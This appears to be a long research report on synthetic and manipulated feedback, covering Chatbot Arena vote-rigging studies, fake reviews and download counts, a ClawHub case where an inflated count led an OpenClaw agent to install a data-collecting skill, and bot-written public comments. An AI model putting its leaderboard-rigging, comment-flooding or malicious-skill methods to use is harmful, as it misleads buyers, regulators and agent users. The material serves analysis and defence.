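*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could also use matches in which the target doesn't appear. Suppose a rival is one point ahead of the target. A fake vote against the rival lowers its score, whichever model it is facing. If the rival has 27,000 votes and normally wins half of them, about 80 such votes remove its lead, and the target moves up. Arena calculates all the scores together, so the rival's lower score also slightly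 changes the scores of the models it has faced.

Min and colleagues also ran their simulations on about 1.7 million past votes. In their main example, Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, rose 15 places when the attacker voted in every match and one place when the simulation added about 27,000 ordinary votes instead. The paper's summary says that "hundreds" of false votes can improve a model's rank, but gains as large as 15 places took far more. With 20,000 false votes, several models gained an average of about 10 places when the attacker voted in every match, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only in the target's own matches.

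Those figures are for an attacker who always knows which two models are being compared. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and a classifier that made mistakes, the average gain was three to five places. Even 100,000 honest votes cast during the attack reduced the gain by only about one place.

Fleisig and colleagues found that, in a set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, many models could each move up two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same gain there might take up to 100,000 false ones. Its code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the researchers' data and would be much easier to move.

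The 100,000 figure may be too reassuring, because many of those 5 million votes concern models that nobody is competing with any more. A new model's rank depends mostly on its own votes and those of its closest rivals. The leader in September 2026 had 27,189 votes, while the third-placed model in the data that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used had 77,509. The site has grown a lot since then, but that probably hasn't made its newest models' ranks much harder to change.

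### What stands in an attacker's way?

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. The site already used software to block bots, limited each visitor's activity and checked for suspicious voters. By January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. The researchers estimated that an attack on a site with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it to train the classifiers.

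Login requirements and per-account limits raise that price because the attacker needs more accounts. If each account could send 100 prompts before it attracted attention, the attacker would need 450 accounts to send the 45,000 prompts required to go from second place to first. An attacker with enough money could still hire people to vote, and the researchers concede that no site could fully prevent this.

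They also considered ignoring votes on repeated prompts. An attacker would then have to train a classifier for every new prompt, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 for those 45,000 prompts. This estimate assumes that a classifier works only on the prompt it was trained for, but the one Min and colleagues built identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts outside its training data.

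A site can also catch crude attacks by comparing each person's votes with everyone else's. When Min and colleagues suspended simulated users who kept giving the same verdict, one such attack lost 80% of its effect. Both teams found that an attacker who otherwise votes like an ordinary visitor is much harder to catch. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that the site can detect anyone who imitates ordinary voters by copying the public ranking. But honest readers would see the altered scores too.

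A leaderboard could also discard votes that contradict a model's record, such as a win for a model that usually loses. Min and colleagues found that even a strict version of this rule only reduced the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. The rule would also discard honest votes when a weaker model gave the better answer.

### Has anyone done it?

The researchers kept their false votes off the live site to avoid corrupting its rankings. Min and colleagues came closest to a live test when they collected real answers from three models through Arena. In each batch of 30 answers, their classifier correctly identified the model behind between 22 and 30 of them. Anonymity on the real site was therefore weak, but the test didn't involve voting, so it doesn't show whether false votes would have got past the checks.

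In January 2025, Arena stated in a note in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Someone has claimed online to have made thousands of dollars by rigging the rankings and betting on the result, but this is unconfirmed.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has manipulated the rankings. A careful attacker's votes would look ordinary, and outsiders can't see which accounts cast which votes. Arena can, but it sells evaluations based on those votes and has little reason to publicize a successful attack. In its current FAQ, Arena invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like and doesn't mention any checks on voters. Fleisig and colleagues, writing in November 2026, list bot detection among the defences that leaderboards now use.

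### First place can depend on two votes

A few votes can change a ranking even when nobody is cheating. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first. Removing just two of 57,477 historical Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model.

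In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Losing to a weaker model lowers a model's score more than losing to an equal, because the Bradley–Terry model lowers the score in proportion to the loser's predicted chance of winning. After a loss, the score drops 1.9 times as much for a model that had a 95% chance of winning as for one that had a 50% chance.

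The researchers' method picks out the most influential votes, so two other votes might not have changed the result. The top two models were so close that a careful reader would have called them tied. But some rankings that took margins of error into account also changed after the researchers removed a small share of the votes.

| Leaderboard | Votes removed to change first place | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
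| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 18 | 10,501 |
| Search Arena (answers that use web search) | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench (prepared questions, expert judges) | 92 | 3,355 |

An attacker can't delete other people's votes, but two visitors who picked the worse answer as a joke could have produced the two losses that decided first place. Careless voting can also change the ranks of models that aren't nearly tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

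### When the votes are honest

In 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on Arena after Meta had tuned it to appeal to voters, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. This is the best-known controversy over Arena's rankings, and it didn't involve false votes. Meta had labelled the model as experimental, but many people assumed it was the version they would get. The public release lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen, and Arena tightened its rules.

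Those voters may well have preferred the answers they chose, so checks on bots and accounts would have found nothing wrong. Singh and colleagues criticise a separate practice, in which a lab publishes the luckiest of many private variants. Even a lab that submits a single model can train it to write in a style that voters like.

Surge AI argues that Arena's voters reward confident writing and heavy formatting over correct answers. It re-rated 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it describes as "52% wrong". Surge sells evaluation services that compete with Arena's. A disagreement also isn't necessarily an error, since honest raters often prefer different answers. The original voters wrote the prompts, so they may have known better than Surge what they wanted. Still, a disagreement rate this high suggests that Arena's votes are a poor guide to what Surge's raters value.

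Arena tries to correct for this with "style control", which adds features of an answer's style to the Bradley–Terry formula, estimates how much they influence voters and removes that influence from the scores. But an answer can persuade people in ways that are harder to measure. *What is LMArena actually measuring* suggests that the rapid rise in leading models' scores may partly reflect greater persuasiveness, though it also lists other explanations. Style control doesn't protect against false votes either. When Min and colleagues attacked a version of the leaderboard that corrects for answer length, the models they targeted still rose by an average of four places. The bets that settle on 31 December use the ranking without style control.

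A group of people could even change a model's rank by voting honestly, if they chose prompts that suited it. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding copies of real votes in a language that a model handled well. Extra votes on Hungarian prompts raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. The simulation allowed up to 10,000 added votes, a tenth of the original total. Checking whether voters are real or sincere wouldn't help, but giving each language a fixed weight in the ranking would. The researchers got similar results when they grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content, and a site would find that kind of manipulation harder to notice.

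Developers might also be able to change the rankings through the models they submit. In the simulation, adding ten copies of one model moved another from 19th place to 4th. This can work when the copied model usually loses to the model being promoted but beats that model's rivals. Fleisig and colleagues tested a scoring rule that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

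## How does false feedback mislead people choosing AI products and safety tools?

A company choosing a chatbot can read its answers, but buyers of safety tools often can't see what the tools missed. A parent who installs a web filter, for example, can't see the harmful pages it let through, and the child who saw them may not mention it. The same problem applies to guardrails, which check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and are meant to block harmful ones. Users mostly notice how easy these tools are to set up and how often they get in the way, so even honest ratings can favour the worse product.

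### How a worse filter earns better ratings

Suppose each child comes across 1,000 harmless pages and 10 harmful ones in a month. Parents hear about every harmless page the filter blocks, because the child complains, but discover only one in 20 of the harmful pages it misses. They rate the filter by starting from five stars and taking off a tenth of a star for each wrong block and a full star for each miss they discover.

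| | Harmful pages missed | Harmless pages blocked | Rating | Rating if parents saw every miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.5 | 10 | 3.98 | 3.5 |
| Filter B | 3 | 2 | 4.65 | 1.8 |
| A filter that blocks nothing | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 (the minimum) |

Filter B lets through six times as many harmful pages as A and still gets the better rating. Parents would have to discover about a third of the missed pages before A was rated higher. Even the filter that blocks nothing gets a better rating than A, at least until parents notice.

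Fake ratings then give the useless filter a further advantage. Its maker could match B's rating if 30% of the filter's ratings were five-star fakes, whereas A's maker would need about two-thirds of A's ratings to be fake. These numbers are invented, but the advantage is general because a useless filter doesn't annoy users and so starts with a high rating.

Honest buyers are also less likely to correct fake reviews of safety tools than fake reviews on Amazon, because a parent who doesn't notice that a filter has failed has no reason to complain.

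Software that detects machine-written text is even harder to judge, because its users often can't see the false alarms either. An editor runs an article through a detector because nobody in the office knows whether a person wrote it. In a complaint against one seller of such software, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, gave the examples of a student wrongly accused of cheating and a journalist whose article is rejected. Those people know the detector was wrong, but they aren't the customers and probably won't be asked to rate it.

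### A service that customers couldn't check

Digital Forensics Corporation, based in Ohio, sold help to victims of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of someone unless they pay. In October 2026 the FTC sued the company, its owner and several related businesses. The FTC (2026) announced that a federal court had temporarily halted their activities, but a judge has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

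In *FTC says 'sextortion' protection companies deceived customers about services*, Johnson (2026) reports that customers paid between $1,499 and $20,000 for a first package of services. The company promised to stop the attack, trace the criminal and report the evidence to the police. The FTC alleges that the company mostly changed the settings on the victim's account to block the criminal, then made up chat transcripts and presented saved map coordinates as the criminal's location. Smalley (2026), reporting for The Record, adds that the coordinates were typically in Nigeria or the Philippines.

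Victims who block a sextortionist themselves would also stop getting messages on that account. A customer could therefore have believed the company had solved the problem and left a sincere five-star review.

The company allegedly paid Uber drivers to post invented testimonials with staged photographs, and directed unhappy customers to a fake version of the website of the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that collects complaints about companies. It also allegedly offered some people partial refunds if they took down their bad reviews. Neither Johnson nor Smalley mentions AI-written reviews, and the use of Uber drivers suggests that the company relied on people instead.

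Removing genuine complaints can raise a product's rating more than adding the same number of fake positive reviews. Suppose a company has 60 five-star reviews and 40 one-star reviews, an average of 3.4. If it gets 30 of the one-star reviews taken down, its average rises to 4.43. It would need to add 180 fake five-star reviews to reach the same average. A fake-review detector would find nothing wrong after the removals, because every remaining review is genuine.

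The real Better Business Bureau page still had many complaints in October 2026. A careful buyer could have found them, but people facing blackmail rarely check carefully before they buy. One customer wrote there that they had signed a contract "out of sheer panic and fear".

### Reviews of business software

Companies that buy software often consult G2, Capterra or TrustRadius, websites where people review products they use at work. Originality.ai ran its own detector on 245,000 reviews from the three sites. In *AI-Generated Reviews Pose Challenges Since Launch of ChatGPT*, Gillham compared the first 11 months of 2022 with the period from ChatGPT's release to autumn 2023.

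| | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Capterra | 15% | 33.6% |
| G2 | 15.2% | 25.6% |
| TrustRadius | 12.9% | 10.7% |

These figures are old, and they were probably too high even when they were new. Before ChatGPT, few office workers would have known how to get a model to write a review, so many of the reviews flagged from that period were probably written by people. If all of them were, and the detector caught every machine-written review, correcting for false positives would lower the later figures to about 22% for Capterra and 12% for G2, and would give a negative share for TrustRadius.

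On all three sites, reviews with the highest ratings were the most likely to be flagged as AI-generated. Gillham takes this as a sign that AI-generated reviews were raising products' average ratings. It might also mean that happy customers write more predictable text ("easy to use, great support") and so are wrongly flagged more often. Gillham acknowledges that some reviewers may have been real users who had a model write up their experiences.

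TrustRadius' *Review Quality Report* (2026) says the company published 18,905 reviews in 2025, or 53.7% of those submitted, and turned away roughly 16,000. Not all of the rejected reviews were fake, since the company also wants reviews to be detailed and relevant, and sends some back for more context. Gillham quoted a 47% rejection rate from TrustRadius a few years earlier, so the rate has barely changed while chatbots have become common. Fakes may not have increased, or the company may be missing more of them.

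The sites disagree about whether a model may write the review. In June 2025 G2 began to accept both AI-assisted and AI-generated reviews, provided the reviewer passes one of its verification checks, such as a check of their LinkedIn profile. It argued that people already use AI to refine and express their thoughts. TrustRadius bans AI-authored reviews on the grounds that a model has no first-hand experience and may misrepresent what the reviewer thinks. It also warns that passing off such text as a customer's testimonial could break FTC rules. (Each company has a commercial reason for its position. G2 tells software sellers that its policy will bring them "expanded reach", and TrustRadius promotes its reviews as a more human source for AI search engines.)

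G2 has a good case for checking the customer instead of the prose. A ban on AI-written reviews catches honest people who wanted help with their English and misses fakes typed by hand.

G2 accepts reviews that a model wrote, as well as those it only edited. If a verified user asks a chatbot for a positive review of a content filter, the chatbot may praise the filter's accuracy, which the user has never measured. The customer and the star rating are real, but the claim about accuracy, which matters most to other buyers, isn't based on anything anyone observed.

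At the same time, G2 was testing a feature that turns recorded calls between vendors and their customers into pre-filled reviews for the customer to approve. A vendor could choose the calls in which customers sounded happiest. Customers who approve a draft might also miss its errors, as people did in Wu's experiment.

G2's policy is therefore easier to defend for star ratings than for review text. If G2 labeled AI-written reviews, buyers could trust the ratings and discount the text, but G2 didn't announce such a label.

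### Download counts that anyone could inflate

Many buyers check a product's popularity before they read any reviews. In early 2026, security researchers showed twice on a site called ClawHub that popularity can badly mislead buyers.

ClawHub offers add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot), an AI agent that runs on its owner's computer and can manage things like email and calendars. Anyone can publish a skill, which may include code, and a malicious one could steal whatever the agent can access.

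In January, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a skill that promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. He used a flaw in the site to add more than 4,000 false downloads. According to The Stack, the skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment. It only displayed a message telling them they had been hacked. In *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, O'Reilly told 404 Media that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded well and immediately began issuing fixes.

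By March ClawHub limited repeat downloads, but the security company Silverfort still found a way around the limits. It published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and inflated its download count, which raised the skill to first place in its category. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports about 3,900 runs of the skill over six days, in more than 50 cities and at several publicly traded companies. Each run sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain; a criminal's skill might have taken passwords instead. ClawHub's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it.

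The 3,900 runs don't represent 3,900 people, since one person's agent can run a skill many times. Nor did Silverfort publish an identical skill with an honest count for comparison, so we don't know how many people would have installed it anyway. An Outlook add-on is useful, and some would have. (Silverfort also used the episode to promote a security add-on of its own.)

Silverfort then asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent chose the company's malicious skill and explained that it had the highest score. ClawHub calculated that score from how well a skill's description matched the request and how many downloads it had, so the agent relied on the false download count without looking at it separately.

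One test can't show how often agents make this mistake, but the mistake could spread faster among agents than among people. If 100 people see the same inflated download count, a few may read the code or pick something else. A hundred copies of an agent that always picks the skill with the most downloads will all install the same one, and if the site counts those installations as downloads, its total will rise further.

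### Do fake stars and downloads persuade people?

Larger experiments found that inflated counts had no effect. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026) studied packages of Python code. Developers can "star" a project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and many treat the number of stars as a sign of quality.

In the spring of 2023, researchers randomly chose 100 of 622 newly listed packages to receive extra stars. Friends and colleagues starred all 100, and a vendor supplied 50 more stars for each of 25 of them. The typical package starred only by friends and colleagues gained about 20 stars, while those that also had bought stars gained about 69. Over the following months, people downloaded the starred packages no more often than the others.

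The second experiment inflated download counts instead. The researchers used a script to download each of 4,823 packages 100 times and left another 19,142 alone. A month later, the typical package in the first group was 75 downloads ahead. The gap stayed between 72 and 75 for the next three months, so the false downloads hadn't attracted real ones.

Shen and colleagues suggest that developers are hard to fool because a bad package can break their own software, so they have reason to check the documentation and the project's history. They expect popularity to matter more when people can't judge quality for themselves. Most buyers of safety tools can't, but nobody has run the experiment on them.

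The false counts were also far smaller than those on ClawHub, where O'Reilly added 4,000 downloads and Silverfort requested more than 20,000. ClawHub listed popular skills first, so a false count made a skill easier to find as well as making it look trustworthy. The researchers deliberately kept their packages too obscure to reach GitHub's list of trending projects. In the download experiment, few developers may have seen the false counts, because the Python registry doesn't display download counts on its package pages. The results are good evidence that a few dozen fake stars achieve little, but they don't contradict what happened on ClawHub.

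People buy GitHub stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of five and a half years of GitHub records for two patterns: accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects, each within a 30-day window. To avoid accusing projects that fake accounts had starred only as cover, the researchers kept only those where suspected fakes made up more than half of the stars in at least one month and more than a tenth of the total.

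That left 18,617 projects with 3.8 million suspected fake stars, a little over 1% of all stars given in that period. The fakes were heavily concentrated, and in July 2024, the worst month, one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign behind it. The method can't prove that any particular star is false, but GitHub had already deleted 90% of the suspected projects, compared with 5% of similar projects chosen at random.

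Most of the deleted projects were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Among the remaining projects that the researchers examined, AI projects were the largest group apart from spam and malware, at about one in six. Many were code for academic papers or products from AI startups. Startups have a reason to buy stars because some investors look at star counts, and stars cost as little as $0.10 each.

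Fake stars did little for a project's real popularity. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% rise in real ones the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with real stars, and after two months the relationship turned slightly negative. This is a correlation, and poor projects may be more likely to buy stars. A startup hoping for long-term users might still take it as a warning. The long-term effect wouldn't matter to someone spreading malware, since 84% of the projects with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

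### Requests are not users

Usage figures can mislead buyers even when nobody is cheating. In June 2026 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, reported that bots made 57.6% of web requests. IBM's *The web's top user?* quotes engineers who point out that this figure includes search engines indexing pages and other software that has long operated on the web. One of them adds that a research agent may run 20 searches to answer one person's question. The figure therefore doesn't mean that more than half of a typical website's users are fake.

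Suppose 100 people use a website. Ninety of them open ten pages each, for 900 requests, and the other ten each send an agent that fetches 120 pages, for 1,200 requests. Software then makes 57% of the requests, although all 100 users are real and only ten of them used an agent.

Download figures have the same problem. Shen and colleagues had to exclude known bots from their data, including services that automatically copy packages to other servers. Some of the remaining downloads may have come from systems that reinstall a package every time they test a program.

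A guardrail that checks every step an AI agent takes can run thousands of times for one customer. If its maker advertises 50 million checks a month, a buyer can't tell whether the product has thousands of customers or a few heavy users. The number of paying customers who renewed would be better evidence of whether people value the product, though it wouldn't show what the guardrail missed.

### Testing the tool directly

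A buyer can learn what a safety tool misses by testing it on examples with known answers. The FTC relied on such a test in its case against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing found that the detector correctly classified about 53% of non-academic machine-written text.

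Workado sold the detector largely to marketers and told them that its training data included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model, which Workado hadn't built or trained itself, had been trained only on academic writing.

A marketing agency that used the detector to check 100 machine-written articles would have expected it to miss two, but it would have missed about 47. Because the agency would have received a reassuring result for each of those 47, it might have been quite satisfied with the detector and rated it highly.

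If all the texts in that test were machine-written, the 53% doesn't measure how often the detector mislabeled human writing. A detector that labeled every text machine-written would score 100% on such a test. The FTC's April 2025 announcement describes the figure more loosely, as accuracy on "general-purpose content". If people wrote half of that content, 53% would be only slightly better than random guessing.

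The FTC approved a final order in August 2025 that requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and to email customers about the settlement. Workado didn't formally admit wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop.

Customers could easily have discovered the problem. Suppose a buyer has a chatbot write 20 marketing articles and runs them through the detector. If the detector catches 98% of AI-written text, it will almost always catch at least 16 of the 20. If it catches 53%, it will catch that many only about once in 80 tests. A buyer can therefore tell the two rates apart with 20 articles, which thousands of star ratings wouldn't make possible, provided the articles resemble the text the buyer wants to check. Workado's detector might well have passed a test that used academic abstracts.

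## Can regulators rely on complaints and public comments?

Regulators can test products, as in the Workado case, and complaints help them decide which of thousands to look at. US state insurance departments received 259,345 official complaints in 2021, which led to 1,474 completed examinations of insurers' conduct, according to *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (2023).

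Many agencies also invite comments before they make a rule. Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that US federal agencies must let people submit "written data, views, or arguments" and must consider every relevant comment. Agencies don't have to do what most commenters want, because a comment is legally closer to evidence than to a vote, but the totals can still sway officials.

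| What the agency wants to know | What it relies on | What fakes can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies treat customers worst | Number of complaints about each | Make an honest company look bad |
| Whether a product has a new fault | A sudden rise in complaints | Set off a false alarm |
| Who supports a proposed rule | Number of comments on each side | Reverse the apparent majority |
| Whether a company broke the law | Dates and documents in a complaint | Waste investigators' time |
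| Whether a proposed rule has a flaw | Facts and arguments in a comment | Supply invented evidence |

The first three uses depend on counting, so fake submissions bias them just as they bias an average rating. For the last two, a thousand copies of an argument add nothing to the first, and one good comment can be enough. Weiss notes that courts blocked federal decisions on Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, in three states after officials hadn't properly considered comments showing that the plans undermined the programme's purpose.

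### Comments from people who never wrote them

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General* for the Associated Press.

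A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. Its contractors attached names and addresses they had already collected, and one used details stolen in a data breach. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and another 1.6 million came from a source the investigators couldn't identify. Neither side's total was a guide to public opinion. But according to internal documents, the industry campaign's organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which suggests they expected the totals to matter.

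Weiss cites an earlier analysis of the text, which found that software had produced more than 21 million of the comments by swapping words in and out of templates. That is more than the number of fakes because a duplicate may express a sincere opinion, as when someone clicks to send a campaign group's form letter.

Language models can avoid the repeated wording that exposed those templates. In October 2019 Weiss tested this with generated comments on Idaho's proposal to change its Medicaid programme. Weiss trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in other states, read about 2,000 of its outputs and kept the best 1,001. A program on an old laptop then submitted them over four days. After 897 comments the government site seems to have blocked the laptop's address, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt.

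The machine-written comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that the agency received. Weiss then withdrew them and identified them to the agency. A test used 108 people who had first shown that they could spot the most obvious machine-written comments. They classified only 49.6% of the comments correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing.

Weiss had to throw away half of what GPT-2 wrote. Anyone repeating the test with a 2026 model could probably skip that step.

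Reading the comments for facts instead of counting them wouldn't have fully protected the agency. One fake comment was written as if by a social worker with over 35 years' experience in Idaho, and described families having trouble getting their medicines. An official could reasonably treat that as testimony. One invented witness might do more harm than 500 comments that merely oppose the plan, although the official could try to contact the witness.

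### Mass emails about clean air

In June 2025, the air pollution agency for much of greater Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 to reject a plan to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff had estimated that the plan would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. More than 20,000 emails opposing the plan had come through CiviClick, a company that sells "AI-powered" campaign software, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* article reprinted by Government Technology. The agency usually receives fewer than half a dozen comments on an agenda item.

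That headline overstates the evidence. CiviClick advertises AI help with writing messages, but nobody has established how this campaign used it. The company's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about one in 25 of them would have had to agree to send an email, which is possible.

The agency contacted roughly 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. The agency said this was too few replies to reach a conclusion. Even if the five were a random sample, their answers would be compatible with a true share of unauthorised emails anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

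Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But board members had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened a court challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about the cost.

A much smaller campaign targeted the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, which was considering whether to delay a rule phasing out gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the letters the agency received. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron, had paid for them. Some residents say they never wrote the comments sent in their names. Agency staff recommended a one-year delay, though it isn't clear how much the letters had to do with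 it. (Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the campaign, but neither has said what the money was for.)

Eighty-five fake letters would have been a negligible share of the millions of comments the FCC received, but most proposals attract far fewer comments. If an agency normally gets five emails about an item, 85 fakes make up 94% of the total. The FCC received roughly 4 million comments that weren't fake, so reaching the same share there would have taken about 68 million fakes.

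Campaign software can also help people say what they think. A British service drafts residents' objections to housing projects, and many of its users presumably do object. But Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that officials have relied on the effort it takes to comment as a sign that people care. When 20,000 people each send an email by clicking a button, an official learns that they have an opinion but not how much it matters to them, even if every email is sincere. The official could tell that they felt strongly if each had spent an evening writing a letter.

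### How much complaint text do models write?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, publishes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 687,241 of them and estimated that by August 2024 language models had written or substantially altered 17.7% of the text. Their method gives an estimate of about 1.5% even when no model was involved, so the true figure may be nearer 16%.

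They didn't get this figure by deciding which complaints came from a model. Suppose the word "furthermore" appears in 1% of sentences that people wrote before ChatGPT and in 6% of sentences that a model wrote for the same purpose. If it appears in 2% of this month's sentences, then

2% = (1 − ε) × 1% + ε × 6%

and ε is 20%. This is the same correction that an analyst can apply to a detector's flags, with a word in place of the detector.

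One word would give a very rough estimate, so the actual method uses many. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang, Izzo and colleagues developed it using peer reviews, which are scientists' evaluations of each other's papers.

1. They collected reviews from before ChatGPT and had a model write others from the same instructions.
2. They measured how often each adjective appeared in sentences of each kind. ("Meticulous" had become about 35 times as common in one AI conference's reviews.)
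3. From these rates, they calculated how likely each new sentence was if a person had written it, and how likely if a model had.
4. They found the value of ε that made the whole collection of sentences most probable.

In tests on mixtures where the right answer was known, the method's errors were less than a third the size of those from existing detectors.

The method still depends on its samples of machine text. The estimate will be too low if newer models use different words or people ask chatbots for a plainer style, and too high if people start using words typical of chatbots in their own writing. The CFPB also can't use the method to decide which complaints to investigate, because it gives only a total.

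Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, did judge complaints one by one. They ran a detector on 1.1 million CFPB complaints and counted only those with an AI score of at least 99%. In March 2024, 9.8% of complaints met this threshold. This is probably lower than the other estimate mainly because the strict cut-off misses complaints that a model only partly rewrote, but also because it comes from five months earlier.

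Neither figure shows how many complaints are fabricated. A company can check a complaint about a wrongly charged fee by looking up the customer's account.

### Do better-worded complaints win more often?

After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3% of complaints that Shin and colleagues classified as AI-written and 39.9% of those they classified as human-written. Chatbot users could have had stronger cases or been more persistent, which might explain the gap, so the researchers looked for a fairer comparison.

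They used two facts about each complainant's postcode area: how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted chatbot use but had not predicted relief before ChatGPT, which makes it more plausible that internet access and language affect relief only through chatbots. The resulting estimate was that using a chatbot raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2 points.

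That margin looks too small. The two facts predict chatbot use so weakly that, on their own, they would leave a margin of tens of points. The precision probably comes mostly from an ordinary comparison of similar complaints, the method the researchers wanted to improve on.

Their experiments are better evidence that wording matters. They had ChatGPT edit real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. They then asked people to imagine handling the complaints and to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. Edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher, both with the general public and with people who had worked in finance. In a third experiment, where the edited versions were the same length as the originals, the gain was 0.17 points.

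In a pilot study, complaints that had actually won money scored about half a point higher than those that hadn't, so an effect of 0.3 is sizeable. But nobody in these experiments was spending an employer's money, and bank staff may learn to give polished writing less weight once most complaints are polished.

Shin and colleagues call language models an "equalizer", and some evidence supports this. In the months after ChatGPT's release, use rose fastest in areas where more people spoke another language at home. Liang and colleagues also found somewhat higher use in areas with less education. An agency that ignored every complaint that looked machine-written would ignore some of the people who find it hardest to complain.

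The advantage may not last. By 2024 use had become more even across areas, and when nearly everyone sends a polished complaint, the few who don't will look worse. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators build writing help into their complaint forms and check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike. That check would also show whether a company's refund rate reflects the merits of its customers' cases or how well their complaints are written.

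### Incident reports about AI products

These cases concern broadband, health insurance, banking and air pollution. None involves complaints about AI products, so any conclusion about AI drawn from them is an inference.

Safety teams and regulators use incident reports to learn about rare harms, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Because genuine reports are few, a small number of fakes can distort the count. If a chatbot's users send 40 genuine reports in a month, 40 fake ones double the apparent rate, though 40 fake ratings would hardly affect the chatbot's average rating.

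A company can't lower that count by submitting reports that nothing went wrong. But someone who wanted to hide a problem could bury the genuine reports under fake ones, even if investigators care only about the facts in each report. Suppose investigators have time to check 100 reports a month and receive 40 genuine ones. They can check them all. If 960 fakes also arrive and the investigators can't tell them apart, a random 100 will include only about four genuine reports.

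Reports about chatbots may also be harder to verify than reports about banks. Anyone can fake a screenshot of a conversation. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question, so an investigator who fails to reproduce a bad answer hasn't disproved the report. The developer may be able to find the conversation in its records if the report gives the account and the time. A regulator without access to those records would have to rely on the company under investigation to check them.

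Reports written with a chatbot may also be inaccurate. The facts stayed the same in Shin and colleagues' experiments, but a worried parent who asks a chatbot to describe what happened may get an account that omits or adds a detail. A bank can correct a wrong date from its records, but in a report that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself, the exact words matter, and a summary might leave them out.

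## Which laws forbid synthetic feedback, and what do they leave out?

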